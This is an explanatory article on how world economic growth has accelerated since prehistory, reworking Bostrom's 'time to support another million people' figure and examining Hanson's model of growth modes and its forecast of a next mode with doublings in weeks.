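# The acceleration of economic growth since prehistory, and whether another revolution could follow

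## How output is estimated over two million years, and what a doubling time measures

The world economy has grown since prehistory, and its growth has sped up. The usual measure is world output, also called gross world product, which is the value of all goods and services people produce in a year. On common estimates, world output took roughly 230,000 years to double when everyone lived by hunting and gathering, roughly a thousand years once farming had spread, and about twenty years in recent decades. Economists disagree about why growth sped up, whether it did so in jumps or along a smooth curve, and whether it could speed up again.

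The two main events in this history are the Agricultural (or Neolithic) Revolution, when people changed from hunting and gathering to growing crops and keeping animals, and the Industrial Revolution, when they moved to powered machinery and factories. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) dates the start of the Agricultural Revolution to as early as 10,000 years ago, and it came to different regions at different times. The Industrial Revolution started in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry, 2023), a review of the long data series, finds turning points in world population at around 10,000 BC and, less securely, around 1750. Income per person (output divided by population) has only the industrial turning point.

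### Growth rates and doubling times

Adding up a year's production requires pricing everything produced, but prices differ between countries and between years. Economic historians therefore use international dollars, a hypothetical currency that buys the same quantity of goods everywhere. According to Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026), the conversion corrects for inflation within each country and for differences in living costs between countries. Most of the very long series use 1990 prices, so dollar figures here are in 1990 international dollars.

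The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. The doubling time is how long output would take to double if that rate held. For slow growth, it is close to 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate. In July 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Australian Industry Group (2026). Dividing 0.69 by 0.030 gives a doubling time of 23 years, and dividing it by 0.034 gives about 20.

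Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. If *y* is the size of the economy and *s* a constant, the amount added per year is *s·y*, and every doubling takes as long as the last. Hyperbolic growth adds *s·y*^(1+*B*) per year, with *B* greater than zero, so the percentage rate is *s·y*^*B* and climbs as the economy gets bigger. Starting from a size *y*₀, the solution is

*y* = (*y*₀^(−*B*) − *sBt*)^(−1/*B*),

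and the bracket shrinks to zero, sending *y* to infinity, at the finite date *t* = *y*₀^(−*B*)/(*sB*). The table follows two imaginary economies that both start at size 1 and both reach size 2 after a century. The hyperbolic one has *B* = 1 and a starting rate of 0.5% a year.

| Size | Exponential: year reached | Exponential: growth rate | Hyperbolic: year reached | Hyperbolic: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
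| 1 | 0 | 0.69% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.69% | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.69% | 150 | 2% |
| 8 | 300 | 0.69% | 175 | 4% |
| 16 | 400 | 0.69% | 187.5 | 8% |
| 32 | 500 | 0.69% | 193.75 | 16% |

Each hyperbolic doubling here takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 200. No real economy can grow that way, so a hyperbola can describe a stretch of history but must stop matching actual growth before its end date.

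In the top row, the formula gives a doubling time of 139 years at 0.5% a year, but the hyperbolic economy doubles in 100 because its growth rate rises along the way. A doubling time describes the current growth rate, and it is a forecast only if we assume that rate will hold.

### The Malthusian economy

There are no national accounts for 5000 BC, so estimates of output rely on an argument that goes back to Thomas Malthus's 1798 essay. The argument is that before industry, better technology increased the population but left each person about as poor as before.

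Ashraf and Galor set out the mechanism as a small model. Farmers work a fixed amount of land, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the last. Parents spend a constant fraction of their income on raising children, so richer parents raise more of them. If irrigation makes every field as productive as two, and land accounts for a third of output, income per person rises by about 26% before the population changes. (One-third is a generous estimate of land's share from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change*, a 1993 paper on population since one million BC.) More children then survive, and income per person falls as the population grows and the land gets more crowded. The process stops only when the population has doubled and income per person is back where it started.

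In the model, that resting level of income equals the cost of raising a child divided by the fraction of income that parents spend on children. Technology does not appear in the formula. The same mechanism applies when population falls. After the Black Death of 1348–1350 killed a large part of the population, the survivors in the model have more land each and are better off until their growing families bring income down again.

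Income settles at the subsistence level, just enough to keep people alive and their numbers steady. Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose estimates underlie most work on the subject, put that level at $400 a year.

J. Bradford De Long, an economist at Berkeley, uses population growth rates to argue that people lived close to subsistence in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), an expanded reprint of an older paper. European settlers in the Americas, who had plenty of land and food, roughly doubled their numbers every generation, growing about 2.5% a year. World population between 5000 BC and 1345 grew at 0.07% a year, which is a doubling time of nearly a thousand years. De Long considers scarcity the only plausible explanation for this slow growth. Skeletons also suggest scarcity, since men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63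 inches in height, compared with 69 inches today. But men before farming were also about 69 inches tall, which is hard to reconcile with the practice of assigning foragers and farmers the same $400 figure.

Ashraf and Galor tested the theory across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used the date each region took up farming as a proxy for technology. To isolate the causal effect, they used the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication in each region. Places with better technology or better land had clearly denser populations. The effect on income per person was about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The population result is more reliable because income figures from before 1500 rest heavily on assumptions.

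When income per person barely changes, output is close to population multiplied by a constant, so population can be used to estimate output nearly as well as measuring production directly. In the series that Roodman (2020) compiled for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, population rose about 260-fold, or eight doublings, between 10,000 BC and 1820. Income per person rose from $400 to $712, less than one doubling. Between 1820 and 2019, population grew roughly sevenfold and income per person nearly fourteenfold, so population alone would miss most of the growth in output. The old link between income and family size had also broken by then. In the demographic transition, birth rates fall as societies grow richer, so extra output no longer leads to a larger population.

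### Building the series

The estimates are most reliable for the modern period. Maddison estimated output country by country, at first from 1820 onward and later, much more roughly, back to the year 1. Our World in Data now uses World Bank figures from 1990 onward. For earlier years, it works backward from the 1990 value using the growth rates implied by Maddison's work and its successor, the Maddison Project. Chaining growth rates in this way keeps a change of source or price year from being mistaken for growth.

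Nearly everyone relies on the *Atlas of World Population History*, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978), for population estimates back to 10,000 BC. According to Kremer, the estimates after 200 BC are based on regional totals that go back to sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and the earlier ones are based on archaeology and anthropology. Newberry calls the method "guess-work", educated at best. Later datasets have mostly copied or adjusted earlier ones.

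Population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC follow two traditions. The older one comes from a 1960 article in *Scientific American* by Edward Deevey, who estimated that there were 125,000 humans in 1,000,000 BC, 1 million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. Deevey multiplied population density by area. For 300,000 BC, he used 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres, which gives about a million people.

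Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, rejected these numbers as forty-year-old speculation in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He replaced them with population estimates that extend the record back two million years. Genetic work by John Hawks and colleagues suggests about ten thousand people at two million BC, and Kenneth Weiss estimated half a million between one million and 500,000 BC.

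Geneticists estimate past population sizes from genetic variation among living people, because a small ancestral population leaves descendants who differ little. Hawks and colleagues argued that our lineage passed through such a bottleneck about two million years ago, and the University of Michigan's *Study puts ‘Eve theory’ of human evolution to rest* reports their view that the genetic data do not rule out simple exponential growth from then on. Roodman still kept Deevey's figures, pointing out that a genetic bottleneck indicates how many people left descendants, which may be far fewer than were alive. Weiss's paper gives a population of half a million, but the density and area it reports multiply to 9.65 million.

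Combining population estimates from different sources can distort a growth rate. Deevey's figures give growth of 0.0031% a year between 25,000 and 10,000 BC, a doubling time of some 22,000 years. Using Deevey's figure for 25,000 BC and McEvedy and Jones's lower one for 10,000 BC gives a doubling time of 58,000 years. Kremer noticed the problem and used Deevey alone to calculate the rate for this one period.

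Estimating output also requires an income per person for these populations. Hanson (2000), a later version of the same paper, locates the real gap between about 1500, when income per person began to rise, and about 1850, when reasonable output estimates begin. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, filled it using a linear relationship between population growth and income. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when Maddison's income per person was higher, and each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with $1,165 more income. De Long interpreted this as Malthus's mechanism and extended the line to earlier periods. With population growth near zero, as a million years ago, the line gives an income of about $340 per person. Growth of 0.1% a year adds about $117.

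Roodman doubts the line because it comes from the decades when the world was leaving the Malthusian economy, so it may be a poor guide to the millennia before. It also has income rising from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison's later estimates show a slight fall, from $467 to $453. Roodman's own series uses $400 for 10,000 BC and earlier, takes Maddison's values for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onward, and fills the gaps by letting income rise and fall with population. But this makes income drop from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, although historians think that survivors in Europe grew richer.

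Whichever rule is used to estimate income per person, multiplying that income by population gives total output. In Roodman's plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, the starting point is 10,000 BC, when 4 million people at $400 each make $1.6 billion for the whole world. The table gives selected dates from his series and the average doubling time for each interval.

| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person ($) | World output ($ billions) | Average doubling time since the previous row |
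|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 400 | 0.05 | – |
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 400 | 0.40 | 233,000 years |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 400 | 1.60 | 145,000 years |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 404 | 2.02 | 15,000 years |
| 1 | 168 | 467 | 78.4 | 950 years |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 1,600 years |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 420 years |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 220 years |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 | 49 years |
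| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 39 years |
| 2000 | 6,077 | 6,057 | 36,806 | 18 years |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | 19 years |

From 10,000 BC to 2019, output doubled about fifteen and a half times. Nearly nine of those doublings took almost 12,000 years, and the rest happened in the last two centuries. The flat $400 at the top of the income column is an assumption, which partly explains why the column shows no jump in income when farming began.

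De Long's preferred series starts much lower, at $0.37 billion in 10,000 BC, with the same 4 million people. It is lower because it adjusts for new goods. Standard methods value past production at recent prices, which leaves out the benefit of being able to buy things that were not available before. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. The adjustment divides every ancient figure by four, so ancient doubling times don't change, but it adds two doublings between 1800 and 2000, which shortens the average doubling time over those two centuries from 34 years to 25. Newberry prefers the series without the adjustment. Roodman also leaves it out, arguing that goods improved between 800 and 1800 too and nobody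 knows by how much. Hanson built his model on the adjusted series.

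## How long it took to support another million people

A doubling time of hundreds of thousands of years is hard to picture. In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines smarter than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) instead estimated how long the world economy took to grow by enough to support one million more people at subsistence income. A few hundred thousand years ago, it took on the order of a million years. By 5000 BC, after farming had begun, it took two centuries. When he wrote the book, it took ninety minutes.

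Bostrom used the comparison to introduce the idea that growth might jump again, but he put little weight on it. He wrote that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not rely on "curve-fitting exercises or extrapolations from past economic growth". Katja Grace (2014) repeated the point in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of the book, when a reader thought her summary made the growth argument too prominent.

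The three figures are about right, but they greatly exaggerate how much growth has sped up, because most of the fall from a million years to ninety minutes comes from the economy getting bigger.

### Rebuilding the three figures

If output can support *N* people at subsistence and grows at a yearly rate *g*, after a year it can support *g·N* more. At that pace, output takes 1,000,000/(*g·N*) years to grow enough to support another million.

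Hanson adopted Weiss's estimate of half a million people for prehistory, and Hanson's growth model gives hunter-gatherers a doubling time of 224,000 years. Dividing 0.69 by that doubling time gives growth of 0.00031% a year, or about one and a half more people a year. At that pace, adding a million people would take roughly 650,000 years.

The answer depends heavily on the starting population. At the same growth rate, adding a million people would take 2.6 million years starting from Deevey's estimate of 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BC, and about 320,000 years starting from his estimate of 1 million in 300,000 BC. The 650,000-year figure also assumes that the population keeps adding people at its initial pace, but a growing population adds people faster as it gets larger. With a steady doubling time of 224,000 years, growing from half a million to 1.5 million would take about 355,000 years.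 "On the order of one million" is loose enough to cover most of these figures.

Hanson's model gives farming a doubling time of 909 years, or growth of 0.076% a year. At that rate, a population of five million in 5000 BC would add about 3,800 people a year and take about 260 years to add a million. Bostrom's figure of two centuries is close to this, but the population estimates don't determine it precisely. In the series that Roodman compiled, the world gained only one million people in the five thousand years before 5000 BC and 163 million in the five thousand years after, when it added a million every 31 years on average. The pace was changing quickly around the date Bostrom chose, so a somewhat earlier or later date could have given a very different answer.

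Bostrom explains the modern figure in an endnote. He takes $400 a year as a subsistence income, so a million people need $400 million a year. He puts world output at about $60 trillion and growth at about 4% a year, which adds $2.4 trillion annually. That is enough to support 6,000 groups of a million people, or another million every 88 minutes. He calls the result an order-of-magnitude approximation.

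| | People output could support at subsistence | Growth per year | People added per year | Time to add a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early prehistory | 500,000 | 0.00031% | 1.5 | 650,000 years |
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.076% | 3,800 | 260 years |
| Bostrom's present | 150 billion | 4% | 6 billion | 88 minutes |

The 4% growth rate is the average since 1950, so it includes the fast growth of the post-war decades. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gave about 3% for the most recent three decades, which would raise the figure from 88 minutes to 117. Hanson's model assigns industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, which would cut the figure to 32 minutes, but Bostrom says the world economy as a whole does not yet grow that fast.

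The rows also measure different things. The two ancient figures count real people, a fair stand-in for output in a Malthusian economy. The modern figure counts people who could exist if everyone lived on $400 a year. Real population growth is much slower. Bostrom says in the endnote that the world gains a million people in about a week and a half. Even that looks too long, since his 2009 article gives a population of more than 6 billion growing by just over 1% a year, which adds a million people every five or six days. In those five or six days, output grew by enough to support roughly ninety million people at subsistence. Nearly all of the difference went into higher incomes.

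### The figure with current numbers

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund raised its forecast of world growth in 2026 slightly, to 3.1%, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). World output in Roodman's series was $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 international dollars. If it has grown by 3% a year since then, it is now about $91 trillion. At the forecast rate, it grows enough in about 75 minutes to support another million people at the same $400 subsistence income, also in 1990 dollars.

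A second version uses the World Bank's current international poverty line of $3.00 a day, or $1,095 a year, in 2021 prices adjusted for purchasing power. If world output is roughly $180 trillion in the same prices, the time is a little over 100 minutes. Inflation only partly explains the higher line. The World Bank derives it from the poverty lines that poor countries set for themselves, and a person can survive on less.

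Both versions use purchasing-power rates. Converting each country's output at market exchange rates gives a much smaller world total, because most services cost less in poor countries. Dividing a market-rate total by a purchasing-power poverty line would mix two kinds of dollar and overstate the time. The growth rate also depends on which exchange rates are used, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives forecasts at market-rate weights in a separate table. Bostrom does not say which kind of dollar his $60 trillion is in.

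One rough check uses no prices. Hanson, quoted in Magnus Vinding's *The future of growth*, describes today's world as about ten billion people with an average income some twenty times subsistence. That is enough output to support 200 billion people at subsistence. At 3.1% growth a year, output rises enough to support another million people at that level every 85 minutes.

Ninety minutes is still a good round number, because the economy is larger than the one Bostrom described but growing more slowly, and the two changes roughly cancel. The slower growth does make a large difference to long-term projections. Bostrom calculated that if growth continued at the pace of the previous fifty years, the world would be 34 times richer by 2100, which corresponds to 4% a year for ninety years. At 3.1%, it would be about 16 times richer over the same period.

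### Size and growth rate

Between early prehistory and when Bostrom was writing, the time needed to support another million people fell by a factor of about four billion. The time needed is 1,000,000/(*g·N*), where *g* is the annual growth rate and *N* is the number of people that output could support, so the factor is the product of the increases in *g* and *N*. *N* rose 300,000-fold, from half a million to 150 billion. Only the increase in *g* is acceleration, and it was about 13,000-fold, from 0.00031% to 4% a year.

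The time needed to support another million people would have shortened even if the growth rate had never changed. Under exponential growth, the same percentage applies to an ever larger economy, so each fixed amount of growth takes less time than the last. In 5000 BC, supporting a million more people took 260 years of growth. If farming societies had kept their 909-year doubling time, it would have taken about three months after ten doublings, a little over nine thousand years later, and 88 minutes by around AD 13,700. At the growth rate of early prehistory, reaching the 88-minute figure would have taken 32 doublings, or some seven million years.

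The time can also fall while the growth rate is falling. A reader's comment in *Hyperbolic growth* uses De Long's estimates to put world output in 1955 at $5.43 trillion, growing at a little under 6% a year. At $400 a head, that economy needed about 11 hours to support another million people. Four doublings bring output to just under $87 trillion, and at 3.1% annual growth the time is 78 minutes. The economy became eight times faster by Bostrom's measure, even though its doubling time rose from about 12 years to 22.

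Other evidence also points to a long period without acceleration. According to Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, income per person in the most technologically advanced countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of that rate rising and some sign of it falling. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise reports that world growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the longer trend. Grace's notes for the *Superintelligence Reading Group* describe an economy whose growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size for several thousand years, until the pattern broke after 1950. The time per million doesn't show this break, because it kept falling.

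Splitting the fall by period changes the picture again.

| Period | Fall in time per million | Rise in size | Rise in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prehistory to 5000 BC | 2,500-fold | 10-fold | 250-fold |
| 5000 BC to Bostrom's present | 1.6 million-fold | 30,000-fold | 52-fold |
| Whole period | 3.9 billion-fold | 300,000-fold | 13,000-fold |

Measured by the time taken to support another million people, the change since 5000 BC looks more than six hundred times as large as the one before it, but the earlier change was nearly five times as large when measured by the growth rate. The two measures therefore give opposite answers about whether the Agricultural or the Industrial Revolution did more to speed up growth. The growth rate is the relevant measure, though its answer depends on very uncertain estimates for prehistory.

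Doubling time is the better measure of acceleration because it gets shorter only when growth speeds up. It also does not depend on the choice of subsistence income, whereas Bostrom's 88 minutes become almost three hours if we set subsistence at $800 instead of $400.

This measure is misleading mainly because it uses a fixed million. Supporting another million people meant tripling total output when the population was half a million in early prehistory, but it means an increase of only one part in 150,000 for an economy that could support 150 billion people at subsistence. A fair comparison uses the same proportional increase for both economies. Tripling output took about 355,000 years at the prehistoric growth rate, and it takes 28 years at 4% a year.

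## The view that growth came in steps and the next could bring doublings in weeks

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson argues that the doubling time of the world economy fell in a few large steps. In this account, the economy spends most of history in growth modes, long periods when one way of producing sets a steady doubling time. Rarely, a much faster mode takes over. Hanson counts three modes so far (hunting, farming and industry), and farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the mode before. If a fourth mode brought a similar jump, world output would double about every two weeks.

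### Fitting modes to the record

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output between two million BC and 2000, taking those from 10,000 BC onward from De Long's adjusted series. The only two earlier points are population estimates from Hawks and colleagues and from Weiss, and they largely determine the doubling time of the hunting mode. The first is ten thousand people in two million BC, and the second is half a million, which Hanson dated to 750,000 BC. That is 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or one about every 220,000 years.

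Hanson's first model is a sum of exponentials, each with its own starting size and doubling time. A small, fast-growing term eventually overtakes a large, slow one. He chose the values that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so an estimate off by a factor of two counts equally in 5000 BC and in 1950. With four terms, the model had an average error of 1.8%.

| Mode in the four-term sum | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Speed-up over the previous mode |
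|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 267-fold |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4-fold |

The 58-year mode has no obvious counterpart in history. Hanson thought it was there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry, but leaving it out made the fit visibly much worse. So he kept three modes and changed the way they combine. In place of addition he used a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

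(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* is the old mode's term, *y* is the new mode's, and the power *a* controls how abruptly growth changes from one to the other. If *a* is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. If *a* is very large, only the larger term counts and the switch is instant. As *a* approaches zero, the transition becomes almost endless.

The overall growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by *x*^*a* and *y*^*a*. When the new term is only a thousandth the size of the old one, a power of 2.4 gives it a weight of less than one part in ten million, so nobody would notice it, while a power of 0.094 already gives it a weight of about a third.

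Hanson's fit produced a power of 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. A power above 1 means the modes substitute for each other, which makes sense for farming and hunting because they competed for the same land and labour. A power below 1 means they complement each other, which makes sense for farming and industry because better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology often improved farming.

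| Mode in the preferred model | Doubling time | Became the larger term | Doublings of output | Power *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The doublings column compares output at the end of a mode's period with what the earlier modes alone would have produced. For industry, the count runs only to the end of the available data.

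A transition is sharp or gradual relative to the speed of the new mode. With the fitted values, the weight of farming rose from 10% to 90% over about 2,400 years, or fewer than three doublings at farming's pace. The weight of industry takes only about 430 years to do the same, but that is nearly seventy doublings at industry's pace.

### A doubling time the world has not reached

The fitted curve is heading towards a doubling time of 6.3 years but is still far from it, and world output has never grown that fast for any length of time. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson explains the gap by saying that the transition to industry is unfinished and the doubling time is slowly approaching six years. On the fitted values, industry does not reach 90% of the weight until the 2230s.

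Even the 15-year doubling time depends on De Long's allowance for new goods. Without it, output in Roodman's series doubled about every 18 years between 1950 and 2000. Spreading the allowance evenly from 1800 adds half a doubling to those fifty years, which shortens the doubling time to 15 years.

Finney (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a mailing-list reply to a draft of Hanson's paper, found the industrial mode hard to believe. He pointed out that the Dow Jones share index had taken more like 15 to 20 years to double for most of the century. He also asked how, with farmers such a small part of the American population, the old, farming-based economy could still be the larger one until 2019, the date in that draft. In the revised paper, Hanson answers that much of the economy outside farming must belong to the old mode too.

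The formula suggests more simply that *x* and *y* are not the sizes of two sectors. At a power of 0.094, it gives a total about 1,600 times as large as either term when the two are equal. Nearly all of modern output comes from the combination, so it makes little sense to ask which industries belong to *x* and which to *y*. This also makes it hard to say what would be doubling every 6.3 years.

Another explanation for the late date appears in the discussion under *Phase transitions and AGI*, a forum post by Ege Erdil that forecasts the next transition from past ones. Industry reached Britain and the Netherlands first, then the rest of Europe, then Japan and others, so a single worldwide curve combines these arrivals into one slow transition. A critic in the same discussion replied that growth was gradual even where industry began. Britain's economy was growing at about 1% a year in 1781 and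 reached 3% only in the twentieth century, both well below the 12% a year that a doubling time of 6.3 years implies.

### How well the models fit

The preferred model's average error is 1.7%, against 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials. Both have the same number of adjustable values, and the preferred model's total squared error is 8.5% smaller. This advantage is slim, but the forecast depends heavily on which model is chosen. Most of the remaining error in the four-term sum comes from swings lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which the model is not designed to explain.

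Hanson also fitted a hyperbola, which had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But that is a single, very simple curve. Johansen and Sornette (2000) also worked with faster-than-exponential growth, and their paper, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the date at 2052, give or take ten years.

A better test is whether a model can predict data that played no part in fitting it. Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900 and used them to predict how much output would grow by 2000. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth and the preferred model predicted 22-fold, while output actually grew 37-fold. The refitted preferred model gave an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, close to the original fit's 6.3, but put the date when industry would overtake farming at about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the model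 is less reliable about dates than about growth rates. However, both doubling times come from fits, and no observed growth rate confirms either.

The preferred model does poorly on a second test, the years since 2000. Its fitted values imply growth of about 5% a year in 2000, rising slowly towards 12%. Output would then have grown by a factor of 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, but according to Roodman it only doubled. Continuing De Long's allowance for new goods at its earlier average pace would raise the actual increase to a factor of 2.3. For 2026 the model implies growth of about 5.7%, compared with an IMF forecast of 3.1%.

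### Why a faster mode would take over

Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth didn't start earlier is that a new mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a minimum size, density or level of technology. In a variant, people stumble on new modes by chance, and a bigger economy gives them more chances. Either way, the next transition should come roughly when the economy reaches a particular size, which is a reason to count doublings of output between transitions. A minimum scale does not explain why each transition should speed up growth by about the same factor.

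A new growth mode starts small. Farming populations, for example, seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before 5000 BC without much effect on the world total. At any time some parts of the economy are growing much faster than the whole, as computer hardware did for decades, doubling every one to two years. Hanson argues that these parts nearly always slow down because the size of the total economy limits them. Very rarely, a fast sector changes the rest of the economy so thoroughly that it keeps its pace as it comes to dominate, and total growth speeds up to match.

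In the opening chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of their 2008 exchanges, Hanson gives a more concrete version. He describes tools that help to improve one another. Sometimes a set of tools is so well suited to this that all of them improve quickly together. These "storms" of mutual improvement usually die out, and he counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

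In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argues that most inventions, even famous ones such as fire, writing and computers, do not change the growth mode. Improving one part of a large system helps the whole less and less, so a breakthrough confined to a small sector cannot speed up the whole economy. Manufacturing was less than 10% of the American economy at the time, and Hanson thought that even a radical advance there would do little more than make capital cheaper. Wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so his candidate for the next transition was machines able to do most human mental work.

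Hanson looked for something that was already growing at the industrial pace before industry took over, and he found science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. He took this as weak evidence that the new mode of growth was a network of specialists sharing knowledge, whereas the old one had spread seeds and artefacts from place to place. By the time of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), he saw new systems of communication between experts, such as scientific societies, as the primary cause of the Industrial Revolution, ahead of the steam engine or any other invention.

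### From 6.3 years to two weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that the size of every speed-up is drawn at random from the same distribution, so past speed-ups suggest how large the next one could be. The preferred model contains two past speed-ups, a 246-fold one from hunting to farming and a 144-fold one from farming to industry.

A third comparison uses animal brains. Since about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal has doubled roughly every 70 million years, and the ratio of brain volume to body volume raised to the two-thirds power has doubled every 50 million years. Together, these rates imply that the size of the largest brain doubled every 34 million years. The hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast. Hanson includes brains because growth in a human-like economy could not begin until there was a human-sized brain, though he grants that brain size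 is not obviously a kind of output.

Dividing 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by the three speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The estimate is precise only because the three speed-ups happen to be similar, and it changes a lot under other reasonable choices.

One such choice is the model. The sum of four exponentials starts from a 15-year doubling time, and its sample of speed-ups includes two small ones, 15-fold and 4-fold. Its possible doubling times for the next mode are 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. Doubling every four years means output grows 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but far slower than doubling in weeks. This model fits the same data almost as well.

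The forecast also depends on the doubling time it starts from. Output took about 20 years to double after 2000, and dividing that by 144 gives about seven weeks. But if industry's true doubling time is 20 years, then industry grew only 45 times as fast as farming, not 144 times. Dividing 20 years by 45 gives 23 weeks.

The IEEE Spectrum version has a slip of this kind. Hanson takes a current doubling time of 15 years, expects growth to speed up 60- to 250-fold, and concludes that output would double in "a week to a month". But 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. The same speed-ups would give roughly the article's range if the current doubling time were 6.3 years.

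The estimates for prehistory also affect the result. The draft that Finney read in March 2000 began at one million BC, and its preferred model had two modes before farming, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years. The step between them is only about tenfold, and using it to predict the next step would have given a doubling time of seven months. The revised paper uses different early population figures and has a single hunting mode, so it no longer includes this step. The farming and industrial modes hardly changed.

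Finally, the speed-ups might follow a trend. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* starts from farming speeding up growth 250-fold and industry 60-fold, and supposes that each speed-up is a quarter of the last. The next would then be 15-fold, cutting the doubling time from 15 years to one. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) extrapolates even more loosely from the same three eras. Growth went from less than a hundredth of a percent a year to a fraction of a percent, then to single digits, so a fourth era might bring double-digit growth and doubling times measured in years.

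| Starting doubling time | Speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (preferred model) | 144- to 246-fold | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| 15 years (four-term sum) | 4- to 267-fold | 0.05 to 4 years |
| 15 years (IEEE Spectrum) | 60- to 250-fold | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| 15 years (Foresight Institute) | 15-fold | 1 year |
| 20 years (output since 2000) | 144-fold | 7 weeks |
| 20 years (output since 2000) | 45-fold | 23 weeks |

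Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time has changed over the years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which first announced the idea, gave a range from one month to four years. The revised paper of May 2000 gave a doubling time "perhaps as short as two weeks", and the abstract of the final version gives one measured in days. "Weeks" is a fair summary of the preferred model, but "weeks to a few years" would better describe the whole family of models.

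### When the next mode might arrive

Hanson used the same method to estimate when the industrial mode will end, assuming that it will last for as many doublings as some earlier mode did. The estimated date depends on which quantity's doublings are counted.

If the doublings counted are those of world output, the preferred model dates the next transition to 1976 if industry brings as many doublings as farming did, and to 1996 if it brings as many as hunting did. Both dates had passed when the paper came out. Industry had already brought more doublings than either earlier mode, although by the model's definition it had not yet fully arrived. Matching the 16 doublings of animal brains moves the date to 2072. The model that sums four exponentials gives 1963, 2032 and 2066 when matched to economic modes, and 2162 when matched to brains.

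The alternative is to count doublings of the industrial term, starting when it becomes the larger one in 2020. Seven or eight doublings at 6.3 years each take about half a century, which gives dates of 2067 and 2075, or 2120 if the mode lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did. These dates also depend on a pace the economy has not reached. At 20 years per doubling, the first would move to about 2170.

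In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson counted nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, and wrote that the world seemed "already overdue" for another transition. His forecast is hard to test because the transition can be overdue without proving it wrong. *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, predicts the change "within a century or so". A reader objected that if growth did jump in 2130, hardly anyone now alive would be around to check.

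Hanson illustrated a possible transition with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same gradual power of 0.094 that he had fitted for industry. He chose 2041 as the first year in which anyone would notice the change, and said that other starting dates would look much the same. In his example, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4% of its previous level in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, which would turn growth of 4% a year into 4.24%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the two million years before 2040.

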